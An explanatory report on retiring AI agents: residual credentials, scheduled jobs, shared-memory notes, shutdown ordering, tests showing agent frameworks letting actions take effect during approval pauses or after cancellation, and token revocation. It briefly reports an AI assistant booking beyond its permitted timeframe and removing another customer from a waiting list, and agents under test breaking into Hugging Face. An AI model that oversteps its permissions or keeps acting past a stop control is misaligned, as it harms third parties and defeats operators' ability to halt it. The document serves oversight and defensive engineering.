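# Decommissioning AI agents: state comparison, credential revocation and provenance records

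## What can outlast a retired agent

Decommissioning an AI agent means permanently withdrawing it from service. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, credentials and memory, which let it act on other systems, for example by reading a mailbox, editing a file or ordering a payment. Organisations retire agents because a better product arrives, a contract ends, or the agent turns out not to be worth its cost. Stopping an agent is usually easy, since an administrator can end its process so that it makes no further decisions. But the changes it has already made to other systems remain. A key it created may still open a database, and a task it scheduled may run next month.

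Residual influence is any way a retired agent's past actions or remaining authority can still affect what happens. It can reach systems whose owners never deployed the agent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most tools for removing residual influence come from older work on identity management, distributed systems, network monitoring and record-keeping. Each tool addresses only part of the problem, so an organisation that relies on one needs to know which influence it can show is gone and which it is only assuming is gone.

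### The parts of a running agent

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes an agentic system as a large language model joined to external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some systems also create sub-agents to handle particular tasks. The harness and the credentials also matter when an agent is retired. The harness is the ordinary program that sends the model its instructions, reads its replies, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The credentials are the keys, tokens and certificates that other services use to recognise the agent.

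When an administrator ends the agent's process, only the harness stops, because the other parts run or are stored elsewhere. The model typically runs on a provider's servers and continues to serve other customers. The services that issued the agent's credentials hold the records that make them valid, and a credential works until it expires or someone cancels it. Memory is stored in a database. The tools are separate services, and helper agents may run in their own processes with their own keys.

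*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) notes that in test environments, a program the agent launched may keep running after the agent has stopped, and so may work it delegated or scheduled. A carrier is anything that can hold or exercise an agent's authority after its process ends, such as a token, queued message, scheduled job or helper agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can start secondary tasks and extend chains of delegation in ways that operators do not always see. An organisation may therefore not have a full list of an agent's carriers.

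### Three kinds of residual influence

It is useful to sort residual influence by what it would take to remove it.

Remaining authority to act is the kind of remnant that someone can cancel. Examples are a live token, a helper agent with its own key and an instruction waiting in a queue. Cancelling is simple in principle, but the organisation has to know that the remnant exists, and the service that honours it has to offer a way to cancel it. Delegation makes such remnants hard to find. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that an agent can pass authority to sub-agents that pass it on again, so many identities may derive their authority from one. It also distinguishes revocation, which makes a credential unusable from then on, from deprovisioning, which removes the identity and its entitlements.

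Changes an agent has made to the world, such as to files, settings, bookings or account balances, remain after its authority is cancelled. Someone has to find each change and reverse it, which is sometimes impossible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

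An organisation has many things to reverse even within its own systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves as they work, lists original memories, summaries of those memories, retrieval indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared artefacts and external outputs. It presents this list as a requirement that earlier studies motivate but do not prove.

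Finally, information that others now hold or have learned from can outlast the agent. For example, a supplier may have read an email the agent sent, or a company may have trained a model on the agent's transcripts. Distributed systems often repair a mistaken action with a compensating one, such as a refund after a wrong charge. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that no compensating action can undo a disclosure to an outsider. The sender can request deletion or send a correction, but has to take the recipient's word for the result.

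The kinds overlap. A line the retired agent wrote in shared memory is changed state, and anyone with write access can delete it. But if another agent reads the line first and treats it as an instruction, the retired agent's influence continues under the second agent's authority, and it is too late to prevent this by deleting the line.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a manufacturer's accounts department runs an invoicing agent for a year. The agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders, prepares payments and maintains a few small scripts. The company then buys a replacement and ends the old agent's process, but six traces of the old agent remain.

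1. A code change with a scheduled job. The agent edited the script that matches invoices to orders, and added a job that runs on the last night of every month.
2. An API key, which is a password for programs. The agent made it so that a helper agent could enter scanned invoices in the accounting system. The helper is still running.
3. A payment to a supplier, queued at the company's bank for release on the following Wednesday.
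4. A note in a memory that several of the company's agents share. It says that this supplier's invoices need no second check.
5. An email to the same supplier, agreeing to shorter payment terms.
6. Transcripts of the agent's work, which the company has added to a training set for a later model.

An agent can leave all of these behind without malice or malfunction. The key and the queued payment are remaining authority. The edited script is changed state, but the job inside it is also authority because it runs each month with the script's permissions. The email and the transcripts are information that others hold. The note is changed state until an agent acts on it.

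The sorting also depends on the date. The company may be able to cancel the payment until Wednesday, but after that the money has moved and the company needs the supplier to send it back.

### What it means to certify absence

Certifying residual influence as absent means showing that none of a given kind remains, within a stated scope and on stated assumptions. For the example agent's credentials, the claim might be that no key issued to the agent, or created by it, still works. The scope is the accounting system and the company's central login service, as of noon on Monday. The evidence is each service's list of live keys, plus a failed login with every key known to have belonged to the agent. The assumptions are that the lists are complete and correctly record who created each key.

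The claim is that no carrier or trace of kind *K* exists anywhere in the scope *S*, and the verdict can be yes, no or undetermined. If *K* is live keys, for example, finding one refutes the claim. To establish the claim, the organisation has to examine every place in *S* and find no live key, or give a reason why the places it didn't examine could not hold one. If the claim is neither refuted nor established, the verdict is undetermined.

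Unknown outcomes will be common where other organisations' systems are involved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a request that times out, so that the sender cannot tell whether the other side carried it out. If a company asks its bank to cancel a payment and the connection drops before the bank answers, the company cannot know whether the payment was cancelled until the bank confirms it either way.

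Research on machine unlearning shows how to limit a claim that something has been removed. Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data, or of a particular input feature, from a model that has already learned from it. *CAFÉ* (2025) describes an audit for features. The auditor queries the model under two settings of the feature and estimates how much the feature still affects the prediction, either directly or through other variables that depend on it. Unlearning counts as effective if the remaining influence is within a stated tolerance. Passing the audit therefore supports the claim that the influence is within that tolerance, not that there is none, and only for the cases tested and the number of queries allowed, if the assumed causal structure is right.

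*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) also applies a threshold, and warns that tests limited to inputs and outputs can be less thorough and worse at locating the cause. Both works deal with predictive models, so the form of the claim carries over to agents but the measurements do not.

A comparison limited to inputs and outputs can miss what an agent left behind. Suppose the manufacturer keeps two copies of its accounting system, and the example agent worked only in the second. In the middle of the month, someone runs a hundred test invoices through both copies and gets identical results. The second copy still contains the month-end job, which no mid-month test would trigger. It also still accepts the helper's key, which has no effect until a program uses it.

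Agents' memories can behave in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reviews studies of poisoned and "sleeper" memories in which planted content persisted and took effect later. Inspecting the stored state directly would reveal the job and the key, but not the email or the payment, which are in a supplier's mailbox and a bank's queue, outside both copies.

Lu therefore proposes an independent verifier whose criteria and records the agent cannot alter. After a shutdown, the verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. It records what it checked, the evidence it used and what it could not resolve. A pass confirms only the conditions checked, and the check should be repeated after any relevant configuration change.

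### What published procedures require

Of the official texts, the Australian Government's technical standard for AI in its own agencies comes closest to a retirement procedure. Its *Statement 40* requires a plan that identifies which components the agency will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose. The agency must also analyse the impact and announce the retirement in advance. Under *Statement 41*, which covers the shutdown itself, agencies must keep the system's compliance records, disable its dedicated computing resources, wipe servers and storage, and end cloud instances so that no data remains.

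The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI extends the last of these duties. It requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission any data or memory specific to the agent, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. Its introduction lists lingering access and unintended agent activity among the reasons.

These duties cover only part of what the example agent leaves behind. The words "specific" and "unique" exclude the note in the shared memory. The list does not name credentials or queued work, though an agency could reasonably count the helper's key as a resource. It also omits messages already sent and transcripts already in a training set. Removing an agent's logs can conflict with keeping compliance records, so an agency would have to decide which logs are records before it removed any. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* suggests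 isolating the suspect material and recording what derives from it before deleting anything, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, published a 2025 list about non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) gives service accounts, API keys and OAuth apps as examples. Improper offboarding ranks first. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) attributes this risk to identities that stay active after an employee has left, a service has closed or a third party's contract has ended. The helper's key fits that description. The entry concerns remaining authority, so it doesn't cover the edited script or the email.

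The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far invited comment on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems at once, as a potential way to revoke agents' identities. The paper sets no procedure for retiring agents.

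The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of them. The NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is "super intelligence", its term for AI) still lists the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come.

The six-agency guidance (dated 1 May in NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026) has chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on retiring them. Several of its recommendations would still handle part of an agent's retirement in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key not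 listed in it. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and delegations that carry an expiry time and a record of who granted what. If the manufacturer had followed this advice, the helper's key might have expired without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

Practitioners fill some of the gap with their own advice, but they do not entirely agree. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping who and what depends on it. He would then deactivate the agent without removing it, and archive its prompts and knowledge base in case the company needs it again. Will Pocknell of the integrator Insight describes an offboarding that cleans up every artefact, almost as if the agent had never existed. An archive makes recovery easier, but it also preserves material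 that somebody could reactivate. A 60-day audit would catch the example agent's month-end job but could miss one that ran once a year.

### How many organisations have a procedure

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) provides the best available figure, reporting that only 21% of respondents have a formal process for decommissioning agents. The Alliance, a non-profit security association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents and so has an interest in the results, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

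The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 19% of organisations are highly confident that they fully retire their agents. Far more take steps at the start of an agent's life, when 59% clearly document its purpose and 68% review permissions.

In the press release, 82% of enterprises reported discovering at least one previously unknown agent during the past year, but the headline states that 82% have unknown agents. The company sells a remedy for this problem, so it has a reason to find the problem widespread, and the headline partly reflects that incentive. The result is still relevant to retirement because nobody can decommission an agent that is missing from the inventory.

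Two other figures also suggest a lack of formal controls, though neither measures the same thing. The Hacker News reported in January 2025 that over 50% of organisations had no formal process for offboarding non-human identities of any kind. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations had no policies for creating AI identities. Oasis Security, another identity security vendor, commissioned that survey.

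The number of agents that will eventually need retiring is growing. IT Brew cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which more than 200 senior leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion reported 53% agent adoption. It seems safe to conclude that formal retirement lags well behind deployment, though the exact share is less certain.

### The "AI debris" argument

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that treating retirement as work on computer systems, as all the procedures above do, is too narrow because an AI system also changes the institution that uses it. He defines AI debris as the institutional, social and technical remnants that persist after active use and still shape decisions, legitimacy and organisational capability. He distinguishes six kinds and gives a question for each that an auditor could try to answer from the evidence.

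A withdrawn system can leave six kinds of debris. It leaves data debris if current records still contain its classifications, procedural debris if the workflow still relies on its outputs, and capability debris if staff cannot do the task competently without it. The other three kinds concern outsiders' lost trust, repairs that nobody is responsible for, and unremedied harm to identifiable people.

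Part of this falls within residual influence as defined above. If the manufacturer's clerks stopped double-checking one supplier because the agent never flagged its invoices, they may keep skipping the check under the new system, and a technical audit would find no key, job or file to remove. Lost public trust also lasts, but it is different because it carries none of the agent's authority or instructions, and no decommissioning procedure could certify it as absent.

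Frimpong's two cases involve systems that scored people and did not act as agents, and one case is stronger evidence than the other. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down women's résumés. Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether the tool affected later hiring, so the case shows only that debris is plausible.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The case is good evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence about the algorithm in particular, because the inquiry judged the conduct of the whole agency.

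Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step withdrawal protocol and lists the documents an auditor should expect to see for each step. The organisation first defines what triggers withdrawal and freezes the "decision footprint" by archiving outputs, logs and data snapshots. It records the system's intended and actual uses, reviews incidents and near misses, and audits its data for contamination. Next it assesses the damage to workflows, skills, trust and fairness. It then opens a route for appeals, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carries out repairs, informs the public and files the lessons.

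Frimpong accepts that an organisation that follows the protocol produces evidence against itself. He therefore expects adoption only where regulators or large buyers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who disclose in good faith. Without that protection, he thinks only the organisations with the least to hide would adopt it.

He also leaves validating his indicators to future research. An auditor can already use the six questions as a checklist, but there is no evidence yet on whether two auditors of the same withdrawn system would give the same answers.

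## Stopping the agent and its pending work in the right order

The order of steps in retiring an agent matters because some steps remove records or access that others need. An administrator who wipes the agent's memory first may lose the only record of the jobs it scheduled, and one who revokes its keys first may be unable to cancel a payment it ordered.

Lu describes a pattern called coordinated shutdown, in which a controller that the agent cannot alter finds the agent's delegated and scheduled work, cancels it and revokes the permissions behind it. Lu wrote the pattern for test environments, but it suits planned retirement because the same kinds of work outlast the agent there. Guidance on security incidents adds two steps, freezing new work and preserving evidence. Together they give this order for a planned retirement:

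1. List the agent's dependants and pending work.
2. Disable any trigger that fires when the agent falls silent.
3. Freeze new work and new credentials.
4. Copy logs and memory.
5. Stop the process.
6. Cancel remaining tasks and schedules.
7. Revoke access.
8. Watch for activity.

### Before the process stops

The list comes first because every later step relies on it. Lu's pattern requires the environment to keep a record, which the agent cannot edit, of each task the agent starts or delegates and the permissions that task uses. The environment makes each entry as the task is started or delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's owner, permitted tools, memory stores and right to create sub-agents when the organisation registers it. Without such records, someone has to reconstruct the list. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* suggests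 working from the stores investigators can reach, the records of what was derived from what, and the routes by which stored content becomes active.

Errors in the list can lead an operator to stop too many agents or too few. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing a single delegation between agents, describes both cases. Stopping every agent below the retired one also stops shared helpers that someone else has separately authorised, while stopping only one deployer's agents misses helpers further down the chain in other organisations' systems. *VERA* defines the agents to stop as those left with no chain of authorisation once the delegation is withdrawn. Poor records tend to make operators stop too much. Lu warns that shutdown may then interrupt unrelated tasks, and Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp an incident's scope could lead to excessive system-wide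 suspension.

Shutting down an agent can trigger new work. Lu gives the example of a program that launches a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator therefore has to disable the trigger before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the agent stops.

Such triggers are normal in systems that recover from failures. In *HearthNet* (2026), which coordinates agents in smart homes, a message broker announces unexpected disconnections, and a root agent marks an agent as unresponsive when it misses two consecutive heartbeats. If the agent failed partway through a routine, the root agent may reissue its unfinished tasks to another agent that has the right capability and can obtain a new authorisation. Reissuing tasks is useful after a crash, but when an agent is being retired it could restart work that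 the operator meant to end.

Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), an agent that shuts down cleanly sends a deregistration message, and the server marks it offline and stops checking for its heartbeat. If the agent instead sends no heartbeat for two and a half intervals, the server marks it unreachable and notifies observers. Because the offline label relies on the agent's own message, it is weak evidence that the process has ended.

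To freeze the agent, the operator stops new tasks from reaching it and blocks it from creating keys, helpers or schedules. This keeps the list accurate while the other steps proceed. If the freeze comes late, the agent can add a job after the operator has finished the list, and nobody will look for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes a suspended state between active and retired, which lets an organisation halt an agent without deleting its audit records.

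Copying comes after the freeze, so that the material does not change during the copy, and before the stop, because stopping the process erases whatever it holds only in working memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists tamper-evident logs, conversation history, retrieved documents and memory snapshots as material to keep. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds startup prompts, skills, plugins, tool definitions, stored summaries and policy settings. It warns that investigators who compare only model weights can miss the parts of the system most likely to contain a problem.

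An operator needs to preserve evidence before deleting anything, even when deletion is the safest way to stop an agent. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, deleting a sandbox prevents a frozen agent from resuming, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But deleting the sandbox before copying its contents may destroy the record of what the agent did.

### Whether stop controls work

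An operator may assume that an agent's actions end when the software reports that its run has ended. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this assumption on agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build harnesses. Frameworks offer controls that pause an agent until a person approves an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan argues that these controls imply a contract with four clauses:

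- Approval: while a run waits for a decision, no action subject to approval takes effect.
- Rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- Resumption: when the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller sees that the run has stopped, nothing further from it takes effect.

Khan wrote small test programs for six open-source frameworks, using ordinary functions in place of an AI model. Each function wrote to a log when its action became irrevocable. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, and none of the frameworks satisfied the whole contract.

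| Framework | Acts during approval pause | Repeats action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | No result | Yes | Acts after the deadline, before the error appears |
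| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that have a built-in approval gate let other actions take effect while the gate was waiting for a decision. They can run several actions in parallel within one step, and the gate pauses only its own branch, so a later rejection cannot prevent actions that have already finished on other branches. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran alongside the gate in the same step took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that came in later steps or depended on the gate did. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

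The cancellation results matter most for retirement. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the run appeared cancelled to the caller. LangGraph.js behaved the same way even without a separate thread. Timeout behavior varied more across frameworks. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which suggests the other frameworks could avoid the problem too.

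Khan rates late actions as less serious than leaks through an approval gate, because each affects only the one action in progress. Ending the operating-system process would also end its threads, but it would not recall a request already sent to a bank. An operator who takes a final copy of the system as soon as the screen shows "cancelled" could miss a change that arrives a second later, so it is safer to wait until every running tool call has finished or failed.

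Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks chosen to provoke the leak. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The leak occurred every time a model requested the sensitive action together with another action. Khan acknowledges that LangGraph's scheduling makes this almost inevitable, so the experiment mainly measured how often models bundle requests on tasks that encourage it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rate is a poor guide to newer models.

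Public reports give some evidence that users encounter these failures. Khan found 13 direct incidents in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated actions, five involved approvals and two involved cancellation. In one of the cancellation incidents, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after cancellation or a timeout. Khan treats the count as a lower bound and does not estimate a rate from it. The five approval reports describe the missing barrier, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

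The leak was rare in ordinary benchmark episodes. Khan recorded 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches containing a sensitive action paired it with a harmless lookup, the combination Khan's live tests relied on. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in nine of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

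The type of task seems to matter a great deal. When Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. An invoicing agent that pays a supplier and emails a confirmation does this kind of task.

Khan also concedes that the contract is only implied by the controls' names, their documentation and advice to practitioners. No framework formally specifies it, so Khan describes the results as a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs. Whether a result counts as a bug matters little to someone retiring an agent, because the word "cancelled" is misleading either way.

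### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool acts, a wrapper around it sends the gate the run's identity, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate refuses the action if an operator has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. Otherwise it holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. The tool acts only after a release, so a leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation but cannot complete its action.

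With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In a separate test on 20 retail episodes, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. Khan mechanically verified a model of the gate's decision logic, then compared the working program with that model over 12 million operations and found no difference.

These results depend on complete mediation, meaning that every action of a given kind passes through the gate that controls it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions bypass the gate. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error, which someone is likely to notice. Actions through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

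An organisation that meets this condition can certify that no further action from a cancelled run will pass the gate. This does not cover actions the gate has already released. Khan gives the example of an approved payment in flight, which the gate cannot reverse. Installing the gate on retirement day also does not help with work the agent has already handed to other systems.

### After the process stops

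Cancelling tasks and schedules works best once the agent can no longer recreate them. Lu's pattern also covers saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. If other agents have already begun work from those instructions, the operator may have to stop that work too. The US government's guidance on incidents during AI training and testing similarly recommends mapping and restricting the ways an agent's code could relaunch, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

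The operator revokes access after cancelling pending tasks, because some cancellations may need the account that created the task. An operator who revokes that account's access first may have to ask each service's administrator to cancel the tasks by hand.

Finally, Lu's independent verifier checks the result. The observation period depends on the longest interval between scheduled jobs, which can be too long to wait, so the operator also needs to inspect the schedule itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats the repair of an agent's stored state as complete only within the repair's stated scope, unless downstream agents and cached policies also pass tests for leftover effects.

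### Revoking first or finishing first

Leaving revocation until nearly the end is the most debatable feature of this order, because the agent's keys work until then and anyone who has stolen one can use it. Revoking earlier stops that sooner but can leave transactions half finished. Some payments take two calls, one to authorise the amount and another to capture it. Khan points out that if the authorisation succeeds and a person then rejects the capture, the authorisation stays in place until someone undoes it. Undoing it may require a key that the operator has already revoked.

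When a retirement is planned, the operator has time to narrow an agent's authority before revoking it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes such narrowing where full termination would cause significant loss, on terms that the parties agree to before any trigger occurs. The operator could limit the agent to the few transactions on the list, set a deadline and revoke its remaining authority when the deadline passes. Khan tested a similar deadline for actions awaiting approval. A separate watchdog program rejects any action that the gate has held for too long.

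The operator can also transfer the pending work. *HearthNet*'s root agent sorts a failed agent's tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked, and reissues in-flight tasks only under a new authorisation. A company could use the same method to pass unfinished payments to a replacement agent and then revoke the old agent's access. An in-flight payment may already have gone through, so reissuing it could mean paying twice. Before reissuing it, the company needs either the bank's confirmation that the first payment did not go through or a transaction key that lets the bank recognise a duplicate.

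In a security incident, operators have much stronger reasons to revoke credentials first, because they cannot trust the agent to finish the listed work and do nothing else. *SoK* recommends revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, freezing queues and taking snapshots of sandboxes, in that order. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also puts revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic and disabling automatic forwarding first. These measures work even when nobody knows where the malicious content is or what triggers it, whereas letting work finish safely requires a task list that investigators can trust. Operators who revoke first have to repair half-finished transactions afterwards.

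The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates urgent key revocation from routine replacement. Responders disable tools, isolate systems and revoke leaked keys during containment, then rotate keys more generally during the later clean-up.

Responders can cut off an agent's access, freeze and copy its sandbox, and only then end the process, because revoking a key or blocking traffic does not erase the agent's memory. This order fits both NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists evidence collection before shutdown, and *SoK*, which puts snapshots after revocation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also ask organisations to preserve model weights and environments as far as an investigation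 needs them. In an incident, evidence collection therefore still comes before deletion, but revocation moves from near the end of the sequence to the beginning.

Triggers that fire when an agent goes silent are harder to handle in an emergency. Blocking the agent's traffic also blocks its heartbeat, so containment can start a task that a planned shutdown would have disabled. Responders have little time to search for these triggers during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to catalogue each system's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens in advance, and to work out what they can isolate without breaking production.

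### The example agent's job and payment

Suppose the manufacturer retires its invoicing agent on a Monday. The bank will release the queued payment on Wednesday, and the month-end job is still two weeks away.

Stopping the agent does not stop the monthly job, because the company's scheduler starts it. Revoking the agent's keys does not stop it either, because the job runs with the script's permissions. The company has to find the job by inspecting the scheduler, since the agent's records may omit it. An employee copies the script and its schedule, disables the schedule, and then decides whether to keep the agent's edit, which the replacement agent may need. Deleting the script first would destroy the evidence of what the job did and leave the scheduler calling a missing file every month. A gate like SoundGate would help only if the job's actions also passed through it and the company cancelled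 the job's own run, because cancelling one run does not block another.

The payment is already at the bank, so ending the agent's process does not recall it. Before revoking the agent's access, an employee checks the invoice and either lets the payment stand or cancels it and waits for the bank to confirm. If only the agent's key can cancel the payment, revoking the key on Monday morning could let the bank pay a bad invoice on Wednesday. If the company suspected that someone had hijacked the agent, it would revoke the key immediately and phone the bank to stop the payment.

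If the invoice is genuine and the company lets the payment stand, the company can certify on Monday that the agent's process has ended, but it must wait until at least Wednesday to certify that none of the agent's work is still pending.

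## Revoking keys, tokens and identities

Services that accept an agent's credentials check the credential, not the program presenting it, so any program with a copy can keep using it after the agent's process ends. How to cancel a credential and how soon the cancellation takes effect depend mainly on what each service checks when a request arrives.

### The credentials an agent holds

A static API key is a long string that a service issues once and usually accepts until somebody deletes it. It is a bearer secret, so anyone who has it can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

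OAuth is a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the account's password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Access tokens usually last 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026).

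A workload certificate identifies a running program. It typically expires within minutes or an hour, and the program's platform renews it automatically. An agent may also work inside a person's session, such as a browser where an employee has logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that services often cannot tell such an agent from the user, so ending the agent's access may mean logging the employee out too.

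| Credential | How to revoke it | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Delete it at the service that issued it | Sessions the agent opened with the key |
| OAuth access token | Ask the authorisation server to cancel it | The token itself, at services that never ask that server |
| OAuth refresh token | Ask the authorisation server to cancel it | Access tokens the agent has already obtained |
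| Workload certificate | Stop renewing it, or publish it as revoked | The certificate, until it expires or services read the notice |
| User's delegated session | End the session and withdraw the user's consent | Separate sessions at connected services |

If an administrator revokes an agent's access token but not its refresh token, the agent, or anyone else who holds the refresh token, can immediately obtain another access token.

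### Cancelling a token

The internet standard RFC 7009 defines how a program asks an authorisation server to cancel an OAuth token. The server marks the token invalid in its own records and returns a success code. It returns the same code for a token it does not recognise, so a success code does not show that the program sent the right token.

Other services learn of the cancellation only if they ask or someone tells them. Under another standard, RFC 7662, a service can ask whether a token is still active by sending it to the authorisation server, a process called introspection. Many services instead check the token's digital signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster and works when the authorisation server is down. A cancelled token passes that check until it expires. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, observe that RFC 7009 already acknowledges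 that some servers may learn of a cancellation later than others.

RFC 7009 handles one token at a time, which is awkward when nobody knows how many tokens exist. A draft standard, Global Token Revocation, lets an organisation ask an authorisation server to cancel all of an account's tokens and require a new login. Liu and colleagues note that the draft separates accepting such a request from completing it, and allows a notice of completion. But completion refers to the issuer's own tokens and logins, and does not require confirmation from every service that might still accept an old token.

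### Removing the identity

Revoking an agent's tokens or deprovisioning its account can leave the agent with access if an administrator does only one. If the administrator revokes the tokens but keeps the account, the agent can use the account to request new ones. If the administrator deletes the account but doesn't revoke the tokens, a service that checks only signatures will accept them until they expire.

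Organisations can use the SCIM standard's delete operation for deprovisioning. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a draft extension that would give agents their own type of SCIM record, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record at the central login service should cancel the agent's credentials there. The login service then has to notify every connected system so that each removes the agent from its access lists. The organisation also has to transfer or shut down any resources the agent owned.

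Two other specifications could carry the notice. The Shared Signals Framework sends security events between organisations in near real time, and OpenID Provider Commands lets a login service order a connected application to end an account's session. Both work only with applications that support them. An API key that the agent obtained directly from an outside service may have no link to the central account.

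*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes four lifecycle states for an agent's identity:

- Registered: the organisation has recorded the agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools.
- Active: the agent can obtain credentials and use them.
- Suspended: the agent has no usable authority, but the organisation can restore it.
- Retired: the agent's authority has ended for good, and its record remains for audit.

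The retired state conflicts with SCIM deletion if the SCIM record is the only record of the agent. After deletion, an investigator who finds the agent's identifier in an old log may be unable to learn whose agent it was. The organisation can avoid this by copying the record to an audit store before deleting the live account, and by never reusing the identifier. A new agent with a reused identifier could also inherit any permission that a connected system failed to remove.

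Suspending an agent shortly before retiring it can reveal dependants missing from the organisation's list. If a report or payment run fails during the suspension, the organisation can restore access while it arranges a replacement.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time between revoking a credential and the last moment at which some service still accepts it. For a token that a service checks only by signature and expiry, the window is

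*W* = remaining lifetime + allowed clock skew,

where clock skew is the difference between two computers' clocks that the service tolerates. For a credential whose status the service looks up and then remembers, the window is at most the cache period, meaning the time before the service looks again. Any delay before the issuer's own records change comes on top. The number of requests that can get through is

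*N* = *r* × *W*,

where *r* is the number of requests per second.

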